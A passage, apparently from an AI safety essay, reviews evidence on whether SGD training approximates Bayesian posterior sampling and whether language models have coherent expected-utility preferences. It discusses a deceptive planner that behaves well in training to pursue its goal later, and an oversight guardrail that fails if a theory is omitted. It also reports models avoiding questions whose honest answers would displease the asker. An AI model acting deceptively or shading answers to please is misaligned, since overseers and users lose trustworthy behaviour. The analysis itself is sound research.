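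exp(−γ‖θ‖²/2T) × exp(−L/T)

The first factor comes from weight decay and is a Gaussian prior that gives each weight mean zero and variance T/γ. The second comes from the training loss and is the likelihood of the data if the targets contain Gaussian noise with variance PT/2. Their normalized product is the posterior.

Suppose a network has a single weight w, which it outputs whatever its input, and its 100 training targets average 1. With γ = 0.5 and T = 0.1, the prior has variance 0.2, and the likelihood is a bell curve around 1 with variance 0.05. The posterior is then a bell curve around 0.8 with standard deviation 0.2, and a long Langevin run spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Without the noise, the run would end at 0.8, the most probable value.

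The temperature has to match the noise in the targets. T = 0.1 corresponds to noise of variance 5, so if the real variance is 1, the run samples from a posterior that gives the data too little weight. Lowering T to 0.02 corrects this, and lowering γ to 0.1 as well keeps the prior the same.

Ordinary training adds no such noise. Its randomness comes from the initial weights and the choice of examples in each batch, which need not have the same effect as the added noise.

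### Bouncing around one minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when the randomness of the batches can replace the added noise. With a constant learning rate (the step size), stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves towards a minimum of the loss and then bounces around near it. They assume that the batch noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is about the same everywhere near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss there is quadratic. The weights then have a Gaussian stationary distribution. The learning rate that brings it closest to the posterior is

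ε = 2S/(Nv)

where S is the batch size, N is the number of training examples, and v is the variance of the gradient noise from a single example, averaged over the weights. With batches of 100 from 10,000 examples and v = 4, the best learning rate is 0.005.

One learning rate usually can't match the posterior in every direction. Suppose two weights don't interact and have noise variances of 1 and 9. At the best learning rate, the first weight's variance is 0.2 times its posterior variance, and the second's is 1.8 times. Mandt and colleagues prove that a full matrix of learning rates, inversely proportional to the noise covariance, would give the exact posterior under their assumptions, but using such a matrix is impractical for large networks.

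Their linear and logistic regression examples fitted the theory well. Deep networks are harder because they have many minima, and the theory doesn't cover which one training finds. The minima are also often not quadratic. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, every pair with ab = 2 computes the same function, so the lowest training loss can lie along a curve. Developers also often shrink the learning rate during training, which removes the spread meant to match the posterior.

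### Counting the functions that training finds

Since many settings of the weights compute the same function, we can compare each function's posterior probability with how often training finds it. The prior over functions comes from picking the weights at random.

For example, suppose a single unit receives two bits and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, with both weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. It outputs 0 on every input with probability 1/4, and computes "at least one bit is 1" with probability 1/4. Four other functions have probability 1/8 each. The remaining ten of the sixteen possible functions, including "exactly one bit is 1", never occur. If the training set shows only that the input (0, 1) should give 0, three functions fit, with prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their posterior probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The prior alone determines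 the odds between these three functions, because the data only eliminate the functions that don't fit.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that in deep networks this prior strongly favours simple functions, and included an early comparison between SGD and approximate Bayesian inference. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained networks with two hidden layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, and stopped each run once the network classified all of them correctly. They then recorded how the network labelled 100 test images, and treated each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns of labels as a different function. They trained a million networks from different initial weights and drew a million samples from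 an approximate posterior.

The same few tens of patterns made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. A pattern's two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 patterns that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other optimisers, architectures and datasets. They conclude that networks generalise well mainly because of the prior, and that SGD contributes much less.

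This is impressive agreement, given that the probabilities of different functions can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. But an error of a factor of ten could still turn a 1% chance that training produces a particular behaviour into a 10% chance. Functions too improbable to appear in a million runs remain untested, and an argument about rare failures depends on those functions. The posterior was also an approximation, calculated with a Gaussian process, which describes Bayesian networks of infinite width.

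### Where the match weakens

Mingard's later doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), includes harder cases. For the small problems, Mingard describes the chance that training finds a function as roughly proportional to its posterior probability raised to some power, usually 1 or slightly more. A power above 1 favours functions that were already probable. If two functions have posterior probabilities of 60% and 40%, a power of 2 changes these to 69% and 31%.

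Statisticians temper a posterior by raising it to the power 1/T. Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a posterior with T below 1 is called "cold". As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable hypothesis.

The match was worse for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs. Samples from the Gaussian process misclassified two of the test images about 75% of the time, while trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. Mingard takes this as a sign that the optimiser learns features that the prior doesn't capture.

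However, the comparison used the infinite-width posterior, which may differ from the actual network's posterior. Göring and colleagues trained two-layer networks of finite width with Langevin dynamics. Once the training set passed a critical size, these networks abruptly aligned with the target function, whereas the infinite-width theory predicts a smooth improvement. Langevin dynamics samples from a posterior by design, so learning new features is compatible with posterior sampling.

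In another of Mingard's experiments, trained networks behaved like the posterior mean instead of like individual samples from the posterior. These networks started with unusually large weights, which weakens the prior's preference for simple functions. Individual posterior samples misclassified 41% of handwritten digits, while trained networks misclassified 9.8%, about the same as the posterior mean.

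*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) proposes a theory of how SGD departs from the posterior. The theory starts from the volume of weight settings whose loss is within some tolerance of a minimum. If the loss is w², making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks this volume by a factor of 100. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, the volume shrinks only by a factor of 10. The local learning coefficient is the exponent that relates volume to tolerance, 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

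Hennick and De Baerdemacker model late training as diffusion through a porous material. The weights spread more slowly than in ordinary random motion, and SGD can't reasonably reach some regions. Within a region, the long-run distribution is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on the learning coefficient and on how freely SGD moves there.

To test this, they trained many small networks on an artificial two-dimensional dataset, sorted the solutions into clusters, and used Langevin dynamics to approximate the posterior. SGD's solutions fell in one cluster more often than the posterior's samples did. After they applied the theory's correction, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. But they chose the correction's length scale by comparing the theory with the solutions SGD had found, so part of the agreement comes from fitting. The theory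 also assumes that training approaches a steady state, and it doesn't explicitly cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

### One draw and the average of all draws

Suppose that after training on some photographs, the posterior gives 60% to network A and 40% to network B. Both classify every training image in the same way. On a new kind of image, A gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and B gives it 0.01. A Bayesian forecasts with the average:

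0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

If training draws exactly from this posterior, one run yields either A or B. The trained network then forecasts 0.99 or 0.01, and nothing in it records that the data did not rule out the other.

Using a single network instead of the average can greatly increase the loss. If the posterior's probabilities are right, the average forecast has an expected log loss of 0.67 nats on such an image, compared with 2.22 for a random draw and 1.86 for always choosing A, the more probable network.

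A single network can still represent other kinds of uncertainty. If 60% of similar training images were cats, training with log loss leads the network to forecast 0.6, and the networks in the known-prior experiments averaged over tasks within a single input. A single draw loses only the uncertainty about which function is right on inputs where functions that fit the training data disagree.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that, for some test images, successive networks sampled from a real posterior switched between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and giving it one near 0. They point out that an average of such overconfident networks can still be well calibrated.

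A developer can recover some of the posterior's uncertainty with a deep ensemble, which averages the forecasts of several separately trained networks. If each run were a posterior draw, ten runs would produce about six copies of A and four of B. But if training behaves like the posterior mean, as in Mingard's experiment with large initial weights, every run may give the same answer, and the ensemble's forecast will look certain even though the posterior is divided.

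### Sampling the posterior directly

Izmailov and colleagues sampled networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which would sample exactly from the posterior if run for long enough. On CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as running ordinary SGD for more than 60 million passes through the training data. On two image datasets and a set of film reviews, the sampled networks' averaged predictions were more accurate than those of either a single SGD network or a deep ensemble.

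The results on corrupted images are evidence against treating SGD as a sampler from this posterior. On test images corrupted in 16 different ways, the posterior average did consistently worse than deep ensembles, and with severe corruption it did worse than even a single SGD network. Individual posterior samples were also much less robust to many kinds of noise than conventionally trained networks, which shouldn't happen if SGD networks are typical posterior draws. The sampler was imperfect, though, because separate runs stayed in different regions for some of the weights, although their predictions mostly agreed.

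These results also weaken the case for making training more Bayesian to improve safety on unfamiliar inputs, because the closest approximation to the true posterior was the least reliable method on such inputs.

In a related dispute, Wenzel and colleagues argued in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks need cold posteriors, and that the ordinary posterior does worse than a single SGD network. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of this effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Without augmentation, they found that the ordinary posterior performed well, and on film reviews it had better accuracy and log loss than posteriors at any other temperature they tried. With augmentation, a colder posterior may be reasonable, since the altered copies act like additional data. Izmailov and colleagues also found that cooling made the posterior more robust to noisy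 inputs. So the posterior that predicts best depends on the test, and a match between SGD and a cold posterior doesn't necessarily mean that SGD is flawed.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive posteriors and ensembles from the same objective. Instead of looking for one best network, they look for the distribution Q over networks that minimises

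average loss under Q + λ × D(Q, P)

where D measures how far Q is from a reference distribution P. If the loss is minus the log likelihood, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is 1, the minimiser is the Bayesian posterior with P as the prior. Without the penalty, any mixture of equally good networks has the same value, so the objective doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

If we ignore batch noise, each training run in a deep ensemble goes downhill from its initial weights, so the share of runs that reach a minimum equals the share of starting points that lead there. A minimum could be reached by 60% of the runs even if its posterior probability were 10%. In the experiment on odd and even digits, the shares were close to the posterior probabilities, but nothing in gradient descent guarantees this on other problems.

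### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

In 2021 Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed an imitation learner that depends on keeping several hypotheses about its human demonstrator's policy, with a posterior over them. For each action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses assigns to it. It takes each action with that probability and asks the human with the remaining probability.

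Suppose the two leading hypotheses are the human's true policy and a deceptive policy that has behaved identically so far. The learner now discovers a fault. The true policy reports it with probability 0.99 and hides it with probability 0.01, and the deceptive policy does the reverse. The learner therefore reports the fault with probability 0.01, hides it with probability 0.01, and asks the human with probability 0.98.

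Cohen and colleagues prove that events that would be very unlikely if the human were acting stay unlikely when the learner acts, and that the learner asks the human less and less often. The proof assumes realisability, meaning that the true policy is among the hypotheses. Without it, all the leading hypotheses might predict the same bad action, and the learner would not ask.

If training yields one network, this safeguard disappears, because it depends on disagreement between policies. In an online discussion of the proposal, one participant argued that the most probable hypothesis models gradient descent better than the full posterior does, and that this hypothesis could well be deceptive. The participant compared two planners that differ only in their goals. A deceptive planner can have almost any goal, however simple, since it will behave well during training to pursue that goal later.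 An aligned planner has to encode everything the humans want, which is much more complicated. A simplicity prior then favours the deceptive planner, and the training data can't distinguish the two.

Another participant had suggested training a network on environments drawn from a prior. If realisability holds, the real environment is effectively one more draw from that prior, so the network can't tell training from deployment and has no signal for when to start misbehaving. On this view, the proposal's main weakness is the realisability assumption rather than the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference. The critic agreed, and seriously doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

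The evidence on training only weakly supports the critic's simplicity argument, because the experiments showed a bias towards simple ways of classifying images and did not compare planners with different goals. But the objection to relying on one network holds whether training picks the most probable hypothesis or draws one at random. An ensemble would help only if it included a network that behaves well. If 3% of training runs produced such a network, there would be a 74% chance that none of ten runs did.

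### A bound for unfamiliar inputs

Many theorems about learning assume that all inputs come independently from a single distribution. They don't cover a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a bound without this assumption. For a Bayesian that averages over all settings of the weights, the total log loss over N predictions satisfies

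total loss ≤ C + Nε + total loss of w\*

Here w\* can be any setting of the weights and ε any tolerance. C is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the prior on networks that match the log probabilities of w\* to within ε on every possible input. If that share is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, C is 1,000 bits, so over a million predictions the Bayesian's average loss per prediction exceeds that of w\* by at most 0.001 bits plus ε. The proof uses the fact that an average over all networks gives the observed labels at least as much probability as the matching networks contribute.

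The bound applies to a forecaster that averages and keeps updating. Suppose the new images from the earlier example arrive one at a time, each followed by its correct label, and B is always right. The Bayesian loses about 1.3 bits on the first image. That label raises the probability of B from 40% to 98.5%, so the loss over a hundred images is only about 2.8 bits. A system that uses only A loses 6.6 bits on every image, or 664 bits in total. The bound doesn't apply to this system, because its weights are fixed and it gives no probability to B.

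Even an exact Bayesian has no guarantee about any particular prediction. It could lose most of the C bits immediately after the inputs change, when mistakes may do the most harm.

If training is only roughly Bayesian, a developer could still average over many runs and reweight them as labels arrive. The bound would loosen gradually, so if training were a thousand times less likely than the prior to land near w\*, C would rise by about 10 bits. But if SGD never reached that region, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory allows, the bound would give no guarantee relative to w\*. Bushnaq also leaves open how to estimate C for real networks.

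### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would average over theories and have no goals of its own. One use they propose is as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the probability of harm is too high.

Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm under a theory with a posterior probability of 60%, and a 20% chance under a rival theory with a posterior probability of 40%. The weighted average is about 8%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% blocks the action. If the guardrail used only the more probable theory, it would allow the action.

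This proposal requires the finished network's outputs to approximate an average over theories, but it doesn't require gradient descent to sample parameters from a posterior. A single network can represent both theories at once. However, that network comes from one training run, and where the training data don't determine how much weight each theory should get, another run might have weighted them differently.

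The worst error would be for the network to leave out a theory. If it leaves out the rival theory, its estimate of the harm falls from 8% to 0.1%. This may hardly change the training loss if few training questions depend on that theory. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computation, but it could improve on average and still omit a theory that matters for safety.

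*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* argues more generally that it is almost impossible to tell in advance which of two approximations is better, because that depends on how the architecture, optimiser and dataset interact. It recommends judging approximate methods by their results in decisions that rely heavily on the desired Bayesian behaviour. For a guardrail, that means testing it on actions where plausible theories disagree about the harm. However, developers can only build such tests for disagreements they have thought of, and they may have missed the same theories as the network.

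## Whether language models choose like expected-utility maximisers

Unlike a Bayesian forecaster, an expected-utility maximiser needs preferences. To test whether language models have suitable ones, researchers usually describe two outcomes, make the model pick one, and repeat this for many pairs. If a single utility function accounts for the answers, the model at least answers like an agent with that function.

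Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) did this with 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They tested 23 models and concluded that larger models have more coherent values. Most later work on the question responds to this paper.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Each prompt labels two outcomes A and B and tells the model to reply with one letter. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ². Their statistical model treats each choice as if the language model drew a utility for both outcomes from bell curves with these means and variances, then picked the higher. The probability of choosing x over y is

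P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a horse has mean utility 0.9 and standard deviation 0.8, while a kayak has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.6. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root is 1, so the language model should choose the horse 79% of the time. The fitting procedure adjusts the means and variances until such predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

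The procedure could easily fit poorly, because it has only 1,000 numbers to adjust and 500 outcomes form about 125,000 pairs. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Cycles made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. But many of the 500 outcomes differ so much in desirability that a cycle would be surprising. For example, ranking $500,000 above $10 and both above an asteroid impact doesn't require a difficult trade-off.

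Two further tests bear more directly on expected utility. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to lotteries as well as to their prizes, and checked whether each lottery's utility matched the expected utility of its prizes. If $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility −1, for example, a fifty-fifty lottery between them should have utility 0. Larger models came closer to this rule, which the fitting did not impose. In the second test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

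Their results on delayed payments fit less well with a single agent whose preferences are stable. GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic discount curve, and such curves fitted larger models better. For example, suppose a payment t months away is worth its face value divided by 1 + 0.2t. Then $1,000 now is better than $1,150 next month, which is worth $958. But $1,150 in thirteen months is worth $319, and $1,000 in twelve months only $294. An agent that applies this curve afresh each time will plan to wait for the $1,150 and then, a year later, take the $1,000.

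### Testing the axioms directly

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and allowed "Indifferent" as an answer. Models that wrote out their reasoning first satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across model families and sizes.

In the continuity test, the model chose between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched to the gamble once and didn't switch back. The independence test checked whether adding the same third lottery to both options reversed the model's choice. Both prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so these tests show whether a model can apply a utility function that the prompt supplies, and reasoning may help mainly with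 the arithmetic. The completeness and transitivity tests did not always supply a goal.

The written reasoning also shows that it can be hard to infer a preference from an answer. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered with the letter for $30.

When given no explicit goal, reasoning models tended to maximise expected money. Qwen3-4B switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger than the payment. When betting on red, it also nearly always chose an urn with equal numbers of two colours over one with unknown proportions. That choice alone doesn't violate Savage's axioms, because the model might assign red a lower probability in the unknown urn, but also avoiding that urn when the other colour paid would violate them.

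Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models without reasoning to choose between pairs of investments. One investment might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. When one investment had a higher expected return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to the maximum of 1.000 for four models.

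The researchers call independence of irrelevant alternatives the weakest axiom. It requires the odds of choosing one investment over another to stay the same when a third, worse than both, is added to the menu. This is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, whose odds changed by a factor of about 15, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose odds changed by about 17%.

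These scores exaggerate the practical difference between models. If the odds rise from 1,000:1 to 15,000:1, the score is very low but the choice hardly ever changes. Gemma's probabilities responded about forty times as strongly to differences in utility as Llama's, so its odds could vary more. Buchanan and Foster find that the order of preference is fairly stable while its strength is not, which matters mainly when two options are nearly equal.

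Some models did even worse on a simpler test, in which A and B were the same investment. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1, where 1 means equal probability for both letters. This does no harm when the options are identical, but it means a single choice between options of similar value may reflect the position of the letter.

All twelve models were risk averse, whereas Qwen3-4B with reasoning was close to risk neutral. The studies used different models and tasks, but reasoning may change which utility function fits a model as well as how consistently the model follows it.

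### What averaging can hide

Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of presentation before they fit utilities. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show what this averaging can conceal. They asked five models to say, without reasoning first, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The models compared them at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave twelve sets of choices per model, or 60 in all.

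In 60% of the sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the more probable answer to every question. When the preferred answer also needed a probability of at least 0.9, only 13% of the sets passed. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, passing the weaker test in ten of its twelve sets and the stricter one in six. Reversing the order of presentation changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons, either producing a different ranking or changing how the answers violated one.

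These figures may conflict less with the cycle rate of under 1% than they seem to. A set of seven principles contains 35 triples, and a single cycle makes the set fail. If cycles were independent and occurred in 1.5% of triples, about 59% of sets would pass. But cycles probably cluster in some sets, which would make the true cycle rate higher.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Averaging can even remove cycles, as this invented example shows:

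| Probability of choosing | One order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| y over z | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| x over z | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The answers form a cycle in both orders, but the averages put x above y and y above z.

Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging over both orders of the options because a model with no preference may always pick the same letter, which averaging turns into an even split. They found that averaging greatly improved the fit. If order-dependent choices reflect indifference, Grok must have been almost indifferent between most of the principles in one of Wasson and colleagues' sets, because reversing the order nearly reversed its whole ranking.

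### Indifference and missing preferences

An even split between two outcomes could mean that the model values them equally, or that it has no preference between them but does not regard them as equal either. Decision theorists call the second case a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

Slightly improving one of two options can help show whether a model that chooses them equally often gives them equal utility. Suppose a model chooses a kayak and a parrot equally often, and prefers a kayak plus $10 to a kayak alone. If the kayak and the parrot have equal utility, the model should also prefer the kayak plus $10 to the parrot. If it still chooses those two equally often, no utility function fits all three results.

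Forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap without such a test, because the model has no way to decline. Mazeika and colleagues mention these gaps, but they measure completeness by how decisively models choose. In Buchanan and Foster's study, completeness means only that the model answers with one of the listed letters. Tak and colleagues count "incomparable" as a violation, but their prompts don't offer it as an answer. An agent with a gap might keep what it has when offered a swap, and none of these measures would detect this.

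In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven graded versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same statement.

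On average, the models met this condition across all seven versions in 59.5% of cases. When they saw two versions of the same outcome together, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so disagreement about which versions were better doesn't explain the failures. The criterion is strict, because one small dip fails the whole sequence. If dips were independent, a 59.5% pass rate would mean a dip at about one step in twelve. Choices also followed a broadly rising trend, and an outcome's grade helped to predict held-out answers. The table gives the percentage of sequences without a dip for the six models tested both ways.

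| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best, which is evidence against coherence simply rising with scale. Three sizes from one family are too few to settle the question, especially as developers may train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones.

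A model whose choices didn't change as the outcome improved would get a perfect score on this test, because a flat sequence has no dips. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average rate of choosing the graded outcome hardly rose from the worst version to the best. Perhaps most of the fixed statements were so good or so bad that the grade made no difference. Or Opus may have stayed evenly split while the outcome improved, which would be a preferential gap. We can't tell which explanation is right from the averages alone, though we might be able to with the answers to individual comparisons.

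### Many utility functions for the same answers

A fitted utility function assigns a separate number to each outcome on the list. Held-out tests usually check new pairs of the same outcomes, so they show little about outcomes that aren't on the list. Suppose one utility function measures human welfare and another measures what people approve of. If the two agree on all 500 outcomes, no choice among those outcomes can distinguish them, although they could rank actions in opposite orders when people approve of something harmful. Andrews's finite-data tests have the same limit.

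Choices between outcomes that are sure to happen don't determine how much better one outcome is than another. Mazeika and colleagues infer the size of the difference from how often the model chooses each outcome, so their estimates depend on the assumption that the noise is normally distributed.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models to put dollar amounts on a user's preferences. The models read a description of the user's tastes and estimated how much the user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In other prompts, they estimated what price change would make the user indifferent between two offers. If a user would pay $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and both cost $300, the better flight's price should have to rise by $100 to make the user indifferent. The study found large, persistent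 disagreements between the two kinds of answer, and no single set of dollar values could reproduce both.

The test assumes that the utility of an offer is the item's dollar value minus its price, which may be wrong for someone on a tight budget. The models were also estimating somebody else's preferences, so the test measures how well they represent a person with one utility function. A model could do this badly and still have coherent preferences of its own.

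### Using the preferred outcomes as rewards

If an agent cares about an outcome, the prospect of getting it should affect what the agent does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities for outcomes in four areas, including policies and saving the lives of people from different countries. These utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

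The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

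The entries written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models could do better work, however. When they were urged to make a strong effort, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons with ordinary ones, with a reliable benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. When success would fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no named cause.

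Producing equally good work for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes doesn't by itself contradict expected utility. If effort has no disutility for an agent, it should do its best for any outcome that is better than nothing. But these models weren't doing their best, since urging them to try harder improved their work. If effort does have disutility for them, they should have tried harder for outcomes they ranked higher. The models may have doubted that the sponsor was real or that better work would win. Their behaviour would then be consistent with expected utility, but utilities fitted to hypothetical choices wouldn't predict how models respond to hypothetical rewards.

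In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), twenty models from ten providers picked one of two tasks and then had to start or complete it, so their choices had consequences. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers the asker would dislike. The fitted scores imply that they would pick an otherwise similar question instead about 86% of the time. As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

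These results are good evidence that models have consistent tendencies in choosing tasks, but it is harder to tell what the models are favouring. Nearly every model preferred "leisure" questions, which a language model wrote to elicit the kind of text that models produce when free to write anything. People wrote the questions in the other categories, and the models also preferred well-written questions, so the preference for leisure questions may partly reflect style. The models may also favour text that they are already likely to produce. Wang and colleagues fitted separate scores for questions and for occupational tasks, so they didn't test whether one utility function covers both.

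### Contexts and characters

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put unrelated software logs before them. These changes give a model no reason to answer differently. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the task the answer was for. They gave five models the same choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task.

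The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but rankings within particular topics varied a good deal. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region the model treats as equal to one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A change of that size would make it about four or twenty-five American lives.

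Exchange rates can change this much while the broad ranking stays the same because they depend exponentially on utility. Mazeika and colleagues model the utility of N lives as a × ln N + b. If two groups have the same a, the numbers of lives with equal utility are in the ratio

N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a)

With a = 0.5, a change of 0.45 in b₂ − b₁ multiplies the exchange rate by e^0.9, or about 2.46. Fitted utilities range from roughly −3 to 3, so the same change would rarely alter a choice between outcomes with very different utilities.

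Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or a longer life expectancy. The answers differed between the two contexts by a statistically significant amount in 37% of the 300 combinations of model, question and pair of contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least, so greater capability did not make the answers more stable here.

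These results show that a utility function fitted in one context can give the wrong trade-offs in another. They don't show that models lack stable values. A person might also give different answers in a school essay and a Reddit post without any change in values, and the model may be predicting what each kind of text would contain.

An explicit instruction to play a character has a larger effect. Mazeika and colleagues had a model simulate politicians by adding a line such as "You are Joe Biden" to the prompt. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as a frightened person, it almost stopped gambling, whatever the expected payoff.

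The same weights can therefore produce choices that fit very different utility functions. The function that researchers find by default may belong to the assistant character that developers train the model to play. Ajayi and colleagues' results offer some support for this. GLM-4.5 had no dips in 79.5% of sequences after such training, compared with 10.1% without it. However, they scored the version without this training by its exact probabilities, which can reveal dips too small to appear in twenty sampled answers.

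All this weakens the claim that the network as a whole is one agent with one utility function. The claim could be kept by letting utility depend on the context and character as well as the outcome, but this function would not predict what the network will choose in an untested context or character. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a capable model in its usual assistant role has a fairly stable broad ranking of described outcomes and of some kinds of task.

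If a network can play many characters, each character might still have coherent preferences. Wasson and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which each answer follows a ranking drawn at random from a fixed mixture. If 90% of the rankings put x above y and 90% put y above z, at least 80% must do both, so the model should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Only 22% of the sets satisfied the conditions for such a mixture. This is evidence against random switching between consistent characters within one prompt format, but if the character changes with the context, each one could still have its own ranking.

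## The argument from coherence to expected-utility-maximising AI

Current language models fit a single utility function only roughly. According to the argument from coherence, more advanced systems will fit one much better, because inconsistent preferences are costly and optimisation removes the costs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, makes the case in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. It has four steps:

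1. If no combination of probabilities and utilities fits an agent's choices, some of those choices cost it things it values and gain it nothing.
2. Optimisation strong and general enough to produce an advanced agent will remove such losses wherever a better alternative is cheap to find.
3. People will therefore be unable to predict any large inconsistency in an advanced agent's behaviour.
4. So they should reason about the agent as if it maximises expected utility.

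The usual illustration of the first step is a money pump. Suppose someone would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, in San Jose than San Francisco, and in Berkeley than San Jose, and will always pay $50 for a taxi to the city they prefer. If they start in Berkeley, after three rides they are back there and $150 poorer.

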